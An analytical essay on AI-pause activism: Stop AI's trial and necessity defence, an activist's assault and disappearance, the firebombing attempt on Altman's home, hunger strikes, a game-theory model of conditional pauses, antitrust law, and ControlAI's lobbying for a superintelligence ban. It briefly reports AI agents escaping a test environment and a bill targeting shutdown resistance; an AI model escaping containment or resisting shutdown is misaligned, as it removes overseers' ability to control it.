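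Imminence was a serious difficulty for Stop AI too. Kaufmyn said before the trial that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Few experts would put the risk so high or so soon, though some of their estimates are still alarming. Local News Matters reports that Stuart Russell, as an expert witness in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, estimated the risk at 1 to 3% a year for ten years. That comes to 3 to 9% over three years and 10 to 26% over the decade. But a court would want to know what danger on 22 February 2025 could not wait until the Monday. The group had announced its plan for repeated blockades four months earlier, and one of its organisers had written at the time that talk of AGI within a year made no sense.

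The defendants' best reply is that nobody might be able to stop extinction once it was about to happen, so the emergency should be dated from the last chance to act. Reichstadter argued this when he said that no one knows which day will be the last. This is a reasonable argument for caution in public policy, but as a legal test it has no obvious limit, because it would excuse trespass on any day by anyone who sincerely feared an irreversible disaster at some unknown date. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment would not have helped the defendants either, because a jury has to judge what they could reasonably believe when they chained the doors.

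The defendants had a stronger argument than the animal rights activists, in one respect, that they lacked legal alternatives. No American agency licensed the training of frontier models in February 2025, so they had no official to complain to. They could also point out that two years of letters and lawful protests had not slowed the companies down. But courts do not usually treat a legal route as closed just because it has not worked yet, and PauseAI was lobbying legislators throughout. At the scene, the police had also offered the protesters another way to protest, a few feet away.

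The weakest part of the defence is the claim that the act would avert the harm. The chain was on the doors of a closed office, the police removed it the same day, and nothing suggests that any training run stopped. The defendants could argue that the blockade would work indirectly, by alarming the public until governments acted. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had won attention around the world and led to the subpoena. That may be true, but it makes the blockade a means of persuasion, which leaves the decision to other people. It also weakens the claim that the defendants had no legal alternative, because there are many legal ways to persuade.

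The comparison of harms looks like the defendants' strongest argument, since almost anyone would accept a locked door to save humanity, but it depends on how much a blockade lowers the risk of extinction. Even a small harm outweighs a blockade that doesn't lower the risk at all, while a reduction of one in a million would save thousands of lives in expectation and make the trespass easy to justify morally. Neither side could have proved the size of the reduction to a jury.

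Stop AI had also planned to tell the court about harms AI was already causing. From jail, Kaufmyn spoke of surveillance, job losses and suicides as well as extinction. Present harms are easier to prove imminent than extinction, but people can sue over many of them or ask legislators for specific laws. Chaining OpenAI's doors on a Saturday also would not have prevented them.

According to ynet, the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. It is unclear whether the judge instructed jurors on necessity as a formal defence or they only heard about her motives before convicting her. Judges elsewhere have been wary of this kind of evidence. On the same day as the *Hsiung* decision, the federal judge in Musk's suit barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports. OpenAI had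 argued that estimates of such risks lacked a scientific basis and would make jurors afraid for their own families. That was a civil case in which neither side had to prove that AI was dangerous to win, so the ruling is a poor guide to what a criminal court should allow.

*Hsiung* did leave future defendants one argument. The court reversed two of the convictions, for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, because a defendant who sincerely but mistakenly believed that necessity made the act lawful might have lacked the required intent. One of Kaufmyn's convictions was for that kind of trespass, and Reichstadter had announced his belief in a right of necessity as he locked the door. But the defendant in *Hsiung* had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor, which are better evidence of good faith than an announcement at the scene. The argument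 would not excuse a simple refusal to leave, since the court upheld the *Hsiung* defendant's conviction for that offense.

### Kirchner's expulsion and disappearance

In late October 2025 Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as leader. Hall thought people who become too frightened shut down, and he wanted a more hopeful message than the group's old chant, "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Kirchner disagreed. At a planning meeting in mid-November he objected to the wording for a coming demonstration and walked out. By Hall's account, Kirchner returned that evening to demand access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him several times in the head. Hall went to hospital, where staff checked him for concussion. He says Kirchner apologised the next day but told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

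Stop AI expelled Kirchner, kept him from accessing its funds and told the police it was worried about what he might do. It says he accepted responsibility for the assault and that members were still in touch with him on the evening of 20 November. The next morning they found his home unlocked, with nobody inside. His bicycle was gone, but his laptop and phone were still there. The group called the police again and warned the security teams of the major AI companies.

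Just before 11 a.m. on 21 November, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that OpenAI told employees to stay inside, and to remove their badges and avoid clothing with the company's logo when they left. In a recording of police radio, police named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at OpenAI sites. Goldman writes that callers told the police he had threatened to "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he owned a weapon. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. No attack followed, and as of July 2026 Kirchner was still missing.

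The public evidence therefore does not fully support the headlines about a murderous activist. Hall, the victim, described an assault, and Stop AI says that Kirchner admitted it. The reports of planned killings come from emergency calls and police radio, and Kirchner has not given his own account. His friends say he was under great strain and feared that AI would kill his sister. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she could see he was depressed but found him guarded when she tried to help. At the press conference before her trial, she used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

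### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. PauseAI said he had joined two years earlier and written 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was close to midnight and "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had joined its online forum months before the attack, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after receiving a firm yes. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

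The established link is thus that he took part in two public forums. Nothing in Goldman's account suggests that either group knew of a plan, gave him a role or helped him. His question about violence was a warning sign, but a forum moderator could do little beyond giving the answer he got.

Both groups forbid violence and did so before the attack. PauseAI also forbids lawbreaking and treats property damage as violence, and its volunteers in the United States sign an agreement to that effect. At protests, its organisers turn away signs with blood on them or wording that could be read as a threat, and they assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. Stop AI allows members to trespass and obstruct, so it has to distinguish illegal acts that hurt people from those that do not. Newspapers often mention the two groups together, and PauseAI has had to explain repeatedly that it did not work with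 Stop AI.

### Extinction rhetoric and violence

Critics think the groups bear some responsibility even if they never encouraged an attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that anxious young people looking for a purpose can become radicalised when prominent figures keep telling them that extinction is near. She accepts that Elmore never advocated violence but says that the talk of doom raises the stakes. City Journal made a similar argument about Kirchner, portraying him as a disaffected young man whom the movement had given a moral reason for violence. It also praised Stop AI for alerting the police, because friends in such cases often look the other way.

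The reasoning behind the necessity defence can also be used to argue for violence, by someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone and that a smaller harm is justified if it prevents a much greater one. The arguments for violence and for the blockade both fail because neither act would prevent the greater harm. Attacking one executive would not stop training at OpenAI, let alone at its competitors, and it would probably turn the public and legislators against everyone who wanted a pause. Stop AI also objects to violence on moral grounds, whatever its effects. At a vigil outside City Hall at the end of 2025, members prayed for the safety of the people who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred.

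It is much harder to say whether the rhetoric caused either man's behaviour. Many thousands of people have heard the same warnings, and two cases cannot show how often such talk leads to violence, or what else was going on in the two men's lives. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups asking for regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders by April 2026, argued that nonviolent organising gives frightened people something else to do. That is plausible, although Kirchner lost faith in nonviolent organising despite having plenty of it to do.

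Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, responded to Kirchner's disappearance by asking activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. This request is more useful than a general call for calmer language, because people who sincerely think extinction is possible can't be expected to keep quiet about it. They can avoid claiming more certainty, or a nearer date, than the evidence supports, and it did not support the 99% figure of 2024. Since then Stop AI has taken advice from members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion on looking after its activists, and it now talks more about surveillance, weapons and jobs. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom".

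## Stop the AI Race: hunger strikes and a pledge to pause if others do

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had helped to blockade OpenAI and had since left Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and interviews about AI, began his own outside Google DeepMind's office in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. The campaign group Stop the AI Race, which demands a conditional pause, grew out of the London protest.

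### What the hunger strikers asked for

Reichstadter delivered a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for an immediate halt to frontier development, regardless of what the company's rivals did. According to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*, he was living on water, electrolytes and multivitamins. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* reported that he was "holding up okay" on the ninth day. His strike lasted 30 days; he had previously fasted for two weeks in a climate campaign. If Amodei would not stop the work, Reichstadter said, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

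Trazzi made a smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, publicly commit to releasing no new frontier models if rival laboratories made the same commitment. He fasted for about a week. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting. Sheremet was still fasting on 13 September, when he and Reichstadter spoke by video call.

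Neither company responded at first. Reichstadter did not get the halt he wanted or, apparently, the meeting. Months later, Hassabis moved towards Trazzi's position. According to Stop The AI Race, he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main request of the group's London protest. His statement doesn't show that the protest changed his mind, since he may already have held this view and had no reason to say so.

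A hunger strike was an odd way to make Trazzi's request. It pressures people by making them look responsible for someone's suffering. That suits a demand they are refusing out of greed or indifference, but Hassabis might well have agreed with Trazzi, and the strike still made him look to blame. The other companies also seemed unlikely ever to agree to stop unless the American government told them to. If so, Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to lobby the government to stop everyone, which is closer to what several chief executives were doing a year later.

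### The promise in one sentence

By early 2026 the conditional promise was Stop the AI Race's only demand. PauseAI UK made a similar demand at its February march in London, where, according to PauseAI, the marchers wanted chief executives to support a pause publicly. For its first march in San Francisco, Stop the AI Race asked every chief executive to commit to pausing frontier development "if every other lab does the same". By July it had worded the condition more carefully, so that every other major laboratory in the world had to pause "credibly".

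Of the added words, "major" prevents a small start-up from blocking the pause by refusing to join. "In the world" includes Chinese companies, and "credibly" means that no company has to stop just because a rival announces that it will.

The pledge appeals partly because signing it would require very little of a chief executive at first. Sloan, who joined the July march, was impressed that the protest movement had an objective companies could conceivably meet. SFist (2026), however, had complained before the March protest that the organisers had not been explicit about what a pause was supposed to accomplish. Trazzi gave part of an answer that weekend, when he said the danger lay in AI that could automate AI research and improve itself, but the pledge does not mention this danger.

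### Marches in San Francisco

The March protest took place on Saturday 21 March 2026 outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The organisers' event page gives attendance as 189, and Futurism reported nearly 200, including former technology workers, researchers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Futurism also wrote that the protesters wanted a complete stop to AI development, but the organisers' demand was for a conditional pause.

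The group assembled a coalition of 13 organisations for a march on 11 July. Trazzi expected about 200 people and lined up speakers including Nate Soares of MIRI and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. The marchers met at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay and walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, put the turnout in the hundreds, so the protest was probably at least as large as the one in March. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the crowd came from the AI safety world and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. Many in the second half presumably came for reasons other than a promise about frontier training.

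The rally on 17 September was much smaller. Amodei had just endorsed slowing the race (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*), and the organisers called a march at a few days' notice for the last morning of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters. PauseAI was signing up tens of thousands of supporters at around this time, so a lack of public interest can't explain the low turnout, which was probably due to the short notice and the Thursday morning timing.

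The demand had also changed. Announcing what appears to be the same march, Trazzi argued that Amodei and Sam Altman had now asked for government intervention and that the federal government had not responded. The marchers would therefore ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within San Francisco. This was a weaker idea than the original pledge. The companies train their models in data centres far outside the city, and a local order would have bound some American laboratories while leaving everyone else free to continue, which the conditional pledge was designed to avoid.

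### The November marches and the Trump–Xi meeting

In the autumn the group turned to the United States and China, whose governments could bind nearly all the major laboratories. Stop the AI Race helped to organise marches on 14 November, a few days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that a separate coalition rallied at OpenAI in October for a freeze and for new laws from Congress.

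L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a march in Paris, organised with the French group Pause IA. Marchers would go from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They would ask the American and Chinese presidents for a deal to stop the AI arms race. The organisers planned other marches the same day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) covered a protest outside OpenAI, with the warning that nobody wins a race towards a cliff. The number of people who took part in the four cities is unclear.

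The presidents had already discussed AI in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump went into those talks saying he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). He evidently did not mean a freeze, since *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that both men had rebuffed calls from American technology companies to slow down. They did agree on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

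The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added little. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) notes that, by Trump's account, they did not go into what "minimum" meant. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) reports that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI in his speech to the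 other APEC leaders.

The two meetings produced a line of communication for emergencies and a vague shared interest in guardrails. The marchers did not get a pause or a treaty, or even talks on one. The emergency channel does nothing to limit training, but it could be useful later, because governments that report accidents to each other have some practice at sharing information about AI.

### A model with two laboratories

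The case for the pledge rests on a claim about incentives, which a simple game makes precise. In the game, two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. The numbers in each cell below show how good the outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both laboratories do best if both pause. The worst result for either is to pause alone while its rival takes the lead. Racing while the other pauses is worth 2, which is better than both racing but worse than both pausing, because the winner would still have built something dangerous.

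Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it pauses and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* if it races. Pausing is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* is at least one half.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both laboratories race and one in which both pause. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so a public promise could help. A laboratory that puts its rival's chance of pausing at 40% will race, since racing gives 1.4 and pausing gives 1.2. If a pledge raises its estimate to 60%, it will pause, since pausing now gives 1.8 and racing gives 1.6.

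If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the expected value of racing becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from pausing. A laboratory therefore does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both laboratories race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from pausing together. A promise to pause does not change this unless someone enforces it.

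Most real situations would lie between these two. If racing alone is worth *T*, and *T* is below 3, a laboratory should pause when *p* is at least 1/(4 − *T*). The required confidence is 67% at *T* = 2.5 and approaches 100% as *T* approaches 3. Enforcement lowers *T*. If racing alone is worth 4 and inspectors would catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 2 for those caught lowers the expected value of racing alone to 3, so a laboratory that fully trusts its rival no longer gains by cheating. A penalty of 4 lowers it to 2 and restores the stag hunt of the first table.

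The tables do not account for the pledge being conditional. No laboratory should end up pausing alone, so in theory signing carries no risk. If the promise were perfectly binding, even a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma should sign it, since it would get 3 if the other signed and 1 if the other did not. Once the pause had begun, however, each laboratory could gain by secretly starting again. Critics who say that no company would ever agree to such a pledge are probably wrong, but they would have a stronger case if they argued that companies would not keep it.

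Even in the stag hunt, promises also reveal less about a laboratory's intentions than they seem to. A laboratory that intends to race still gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival pauses, so it too has a reason to promise a pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. The word "credibly" is therefore important in the group's sentence.

A pause becomes harder to achieve as more laboratories are involved. If one laboratory's refusal is enough to ruin the pause, A needs to believe that all its rivals will stop. With five rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 87% likely to pause for there to be an even chance that all five do. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because they would watch one another, and a few early pledges could make the rest more likely. They would also need a common starting date, because if every laboratory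 waits for the others to stop first, all of them can go on training indefinitely without breaking their pledges.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a variant with a better trigger. Individual researchers would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a few months once a set number of their peers across all the frontier laboratories had signed the same pledge. They wouldn't have to wait for others to stop first or need a chief executive's permission. But the stoppage would be short enough that a company could wait for its staff to come back. The stoppage is meant to get governments' attention.

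### Whether racing alone pays

Supporters of the pledge think the first table is closer to the truth. If a superintelligent system might escape everyone's control, including its maker's, then building it first is worth much less than it seems. Campaigners made this claim in their November slogan about the cliff, and some people inside the companies accept at least part of it. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are.

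Others think the temptation is larger. In July, Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company can risk slowing down alone. That description fits the second table only if a company would also want to race while everyone else paused. Executives quoted in such articles rarely say they would. They usually say they cannot stop first, which is true in both tables.

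The disagreement is at least partly about how dangerous AI is. A chief executive who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny will see racing alone as an excellent result, while one who thinks it is high will not. Suppose the two run competing companies, and A faces the payoffs in the first table while B faces those in the second. B will race whatever A does, and A can work this out, so A's best reply is to race as well. One competitor who is confident that disaster is unlikely is therefore enough to prevent a purely voluntary pause, even if the others sincerely want one.

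Many critics expect that competitor to be Chinese. In July, when employees of the leading companies published their petition on pacing AI, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports this alongside a retort from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, that the companies "could just stop". The conditional pledge partly answers both. It doesn't require American companies to wait while China continues, and its condition reflects why a company that wants a pause might not stop on its own.

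But Catalini's question also applies to the pledge. If the Chinese laboratories don't join, the condition is never met and the pledge changes nothing. They have little reason to trust an American offer at the moment. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Such restrictions might help American companies keep more of their lead during a pause, because their rivals would catch up more slowly. Beijing could easily see the restrictions and a pause together as an attempt to lock in that lead. Xi's calls for human control of AI suggest that he sees some of the danger, but they fall far short of ordering Chinese companies to stop training.

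Verification is another problem. Fortune (2026) reports that people in the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at once. Some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and mutual limits, though a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. In the model, poor verification makes cheating more attractive, because a cheat is less likely to be punished, and makes each laboratory less confident that the others have stopped.

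Current evidence makes the second table, or something near it, the safer assumption for a pause between the United States and China. The first may be realistic for the leading American companies, because their leaders talk about the danger in similar terms and their staff move between them and would probably notice a secret training run. But it would no longer apply if even one company thought differently.

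### What the chief executives have said

No chief executive of a leading AI company is known to have made the promise in the form the group wants, though several have come close. Hassabis said he was open to a conditional pause. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers verifiably did, but Trazzi objects that "expects" is not a commitment. He is right that the difference matters, because rivals learn something about Anthropic's current thinking but can't accuse it of breaking its word if it later decides otherwise.

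In July 2026 Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down. By mid-September he and Amodei had both called for the government to help set the pace. The Next Web notes that chief executives who set the pace of the race themselves signed the July petition, and that its signatories concede no company or country will slow down on its own.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees with the protesters. He told the *New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", and complained that talk about the technology was overwhelmingly full of doom. A pledge that depends on every major laboratory gives Meta a veto, and so more influence than its market share alone would. But protesters concentrated on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders already agreed with much of their message. Meta was not on the announced route of either large march in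 San Francisco, though it was a stop on PauseAI's route through London in February.

The friendlier statements can also be read cynically. The Next Web reports that some critics see every safety letter from the big laboratories as an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. A pause on new frontier models would leave the current leaders selling the world's best systems, with nobody allowed to overtake them. A company could want a pause for safety and also profit from it, so this advantage doesn't prove bad faith, but it does explain why courts and regulators might closely examine any agreement the companies made among themselves.

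### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors in the United States to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A joint decision by the leading laboratories to stop developing better models could look very much like such an agreement, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could ban its engineers from competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

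A conditional pledge raises a legal problem, because a company can break the law just by publicly offering to stop competing if a rival does the same. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out the terms on which it would end a price war, and Valassis settled. A promise to pause dangerous research is different from an offer to raise prices, but a company's lawyers would notice the similarity.

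Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can usually share methods for testing models, or tell each other about security flaws, without restraining competition. Agreeing on when to stop training, as Stop the AI Race wants them to do, carries much more antitrust risk.

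On 18 September 2026, the day after the small rally at Dreamforce, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit looks weak. The plaintiffs would have to show an agreement, and several executives expressing the same worry in the same month does not amount to one. American law also protects companies that ask the government to regulate their industry, even when the regulation would benefit them. But the suit gives every chief executive a reason to avoid the exact words the protesters are asking for, and to address any call for a slowdown to Washington instead of to rivals.

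If Congress or a regulator with the necessary powers ordered a pause, companies could comply without agreeing on anything among themselves. Without such an order, they could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would learn from guidance what the government intends to do, but only an exemption written into law could reliably stop their customers from suing.

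## ControlAI: persuading legislators to ban superintelligence

ControlAI, a nonprofit that works mainly in Britain and North America, wants a law that would permanently ban superintelligence, while Stop the AI Race asks companies for a promise. ControlAI leaves marches and blockades to other groups. Its paid staff brief legislators one at a time, ask each for a public statement of support and count those who agree. PauseAI also lobbies, but mostly through volunteers.

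### How a briefing becomes a signature

lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in the British Parliament. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a short statement. ControlAI then publishes the signatories' names and later encourages supportive legislators to act in parliament, for example by proposing an amendment.

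About three people did this work in Britain. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. ControlAI also helps the public email their representatives, but this has won far fewer signatures. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages, which on their own brought in an estimated five to ten supporters.

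lgonza considers this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians. That is about 45 a year, against ControlAI's 94. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are MPs, and if we count MPs alone, both campaigns gained about 35 a year. Matching an established climate campaign is still impressive for a group whose subject most politicians had never heard of. The comparison comes from a friendly source, since lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI.

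Recruitment seems to have slowed. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea counted more than 110 British supporters after little more than a year. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* put the total at only "over 125". The staff may have turned to other work or already reached the legislators who were easiest to persuade.

The statement that British supporters signed recognises the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not call for a ban, so someone could sign it and still prefer licensing to prohibition. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further, calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Martin Champoux signed it on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs.

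### Results in four countries

By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. The table combines its latest supporter counts with lgonza's meeting counts for May.

| Country | Meetings | Public supporters | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 160 | More than 125 | Two debates in the House of Lords, an amendment and a bill |
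| Canada | 100 lawmakers | More than 30 | Parliamentary hearings |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff from more than 90 offices | No published count | Two proposals for bans, though ControlAI's part in them is unclear |
| Germany | No separate count | One named | Nothing known |

ControlAI says it has reached over 100 "members of Congress and staff" in the United States, but most were staff. Its German campaign has barely begun. The *Campaign Statement* for Germany names one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and still contains a sentence about what Canada should negotiate.

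Britain's House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, a peer asked the government to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, opened the second by asking about plans for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, defended the existing system, in which the AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation and regulators oversee AI where people use it.

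In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as a last resort. PauseAI UK was also trying to amend the bill. MPs had not considered Sobel's amendment by May.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. He told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that this bill would not get it, although ministers were considering narrower national security measures.

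Three days later ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers. The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the longer list of 125. Sobel and the other signatories also wanted Britain to raise the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it.

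ControlAI has had much less contact with ministers than with backbenchers. lgonza found records of at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Having so little contact with ministers is a serious weakness because the government controls most parliamentary time.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Sanders's office says in its summary that an agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.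 Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty". Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

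Pinsent Masons thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to progress far in a Republican-majority Congress. By 1 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for limits on superintelligent AI, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), but a limit can be much weaker than a ban.

### What would be illegal

ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence but keep specialised AI, which it credits with advancing science and medicine. On its website, it defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Courts could not easily apply that definition, so ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* uses a legal one. A system would count as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Developing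 one intentionally or recklessly would be a crime.

The draft would also control three kinds of "precursor". Suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the suppliers knew, why. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. The draft would ban automated AI research, meaning research in which AI systems choose the goals or methods without a person approving each important stage.

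These provisions reach well beyond superintelligence. If a company's new model became materially better at hacking, the court would presume the company's work had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored a risk a reasonable developer would not have taken. But general models tend to improve at hacking and persuasion as they improve at other tasks, so a cautious lawyer might advise against training any new frontier model in Britain. In practice, the ban could work much like the pause PauseAI wants.

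Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever was greater. Courts would normally order the model destroyed. The law would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. It could cover research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters even if the training ran on computers abroad, although Google could move the researchers abroad too.

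### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Connor Leahy, ControlAI's American director, built his own version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model as a student in 2019 and found that he could not understand how it worked. He told Democracy Now! that making a superintelligence should be a crime, just as it is "illegal to build a nuclear bomb". No state would let a private company build a nuclear bomb merely because the company promised to be careful, and an accident with one could kill people in countries that had no say in building it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Leahy thinks, the same reasons for a ban apply to it.

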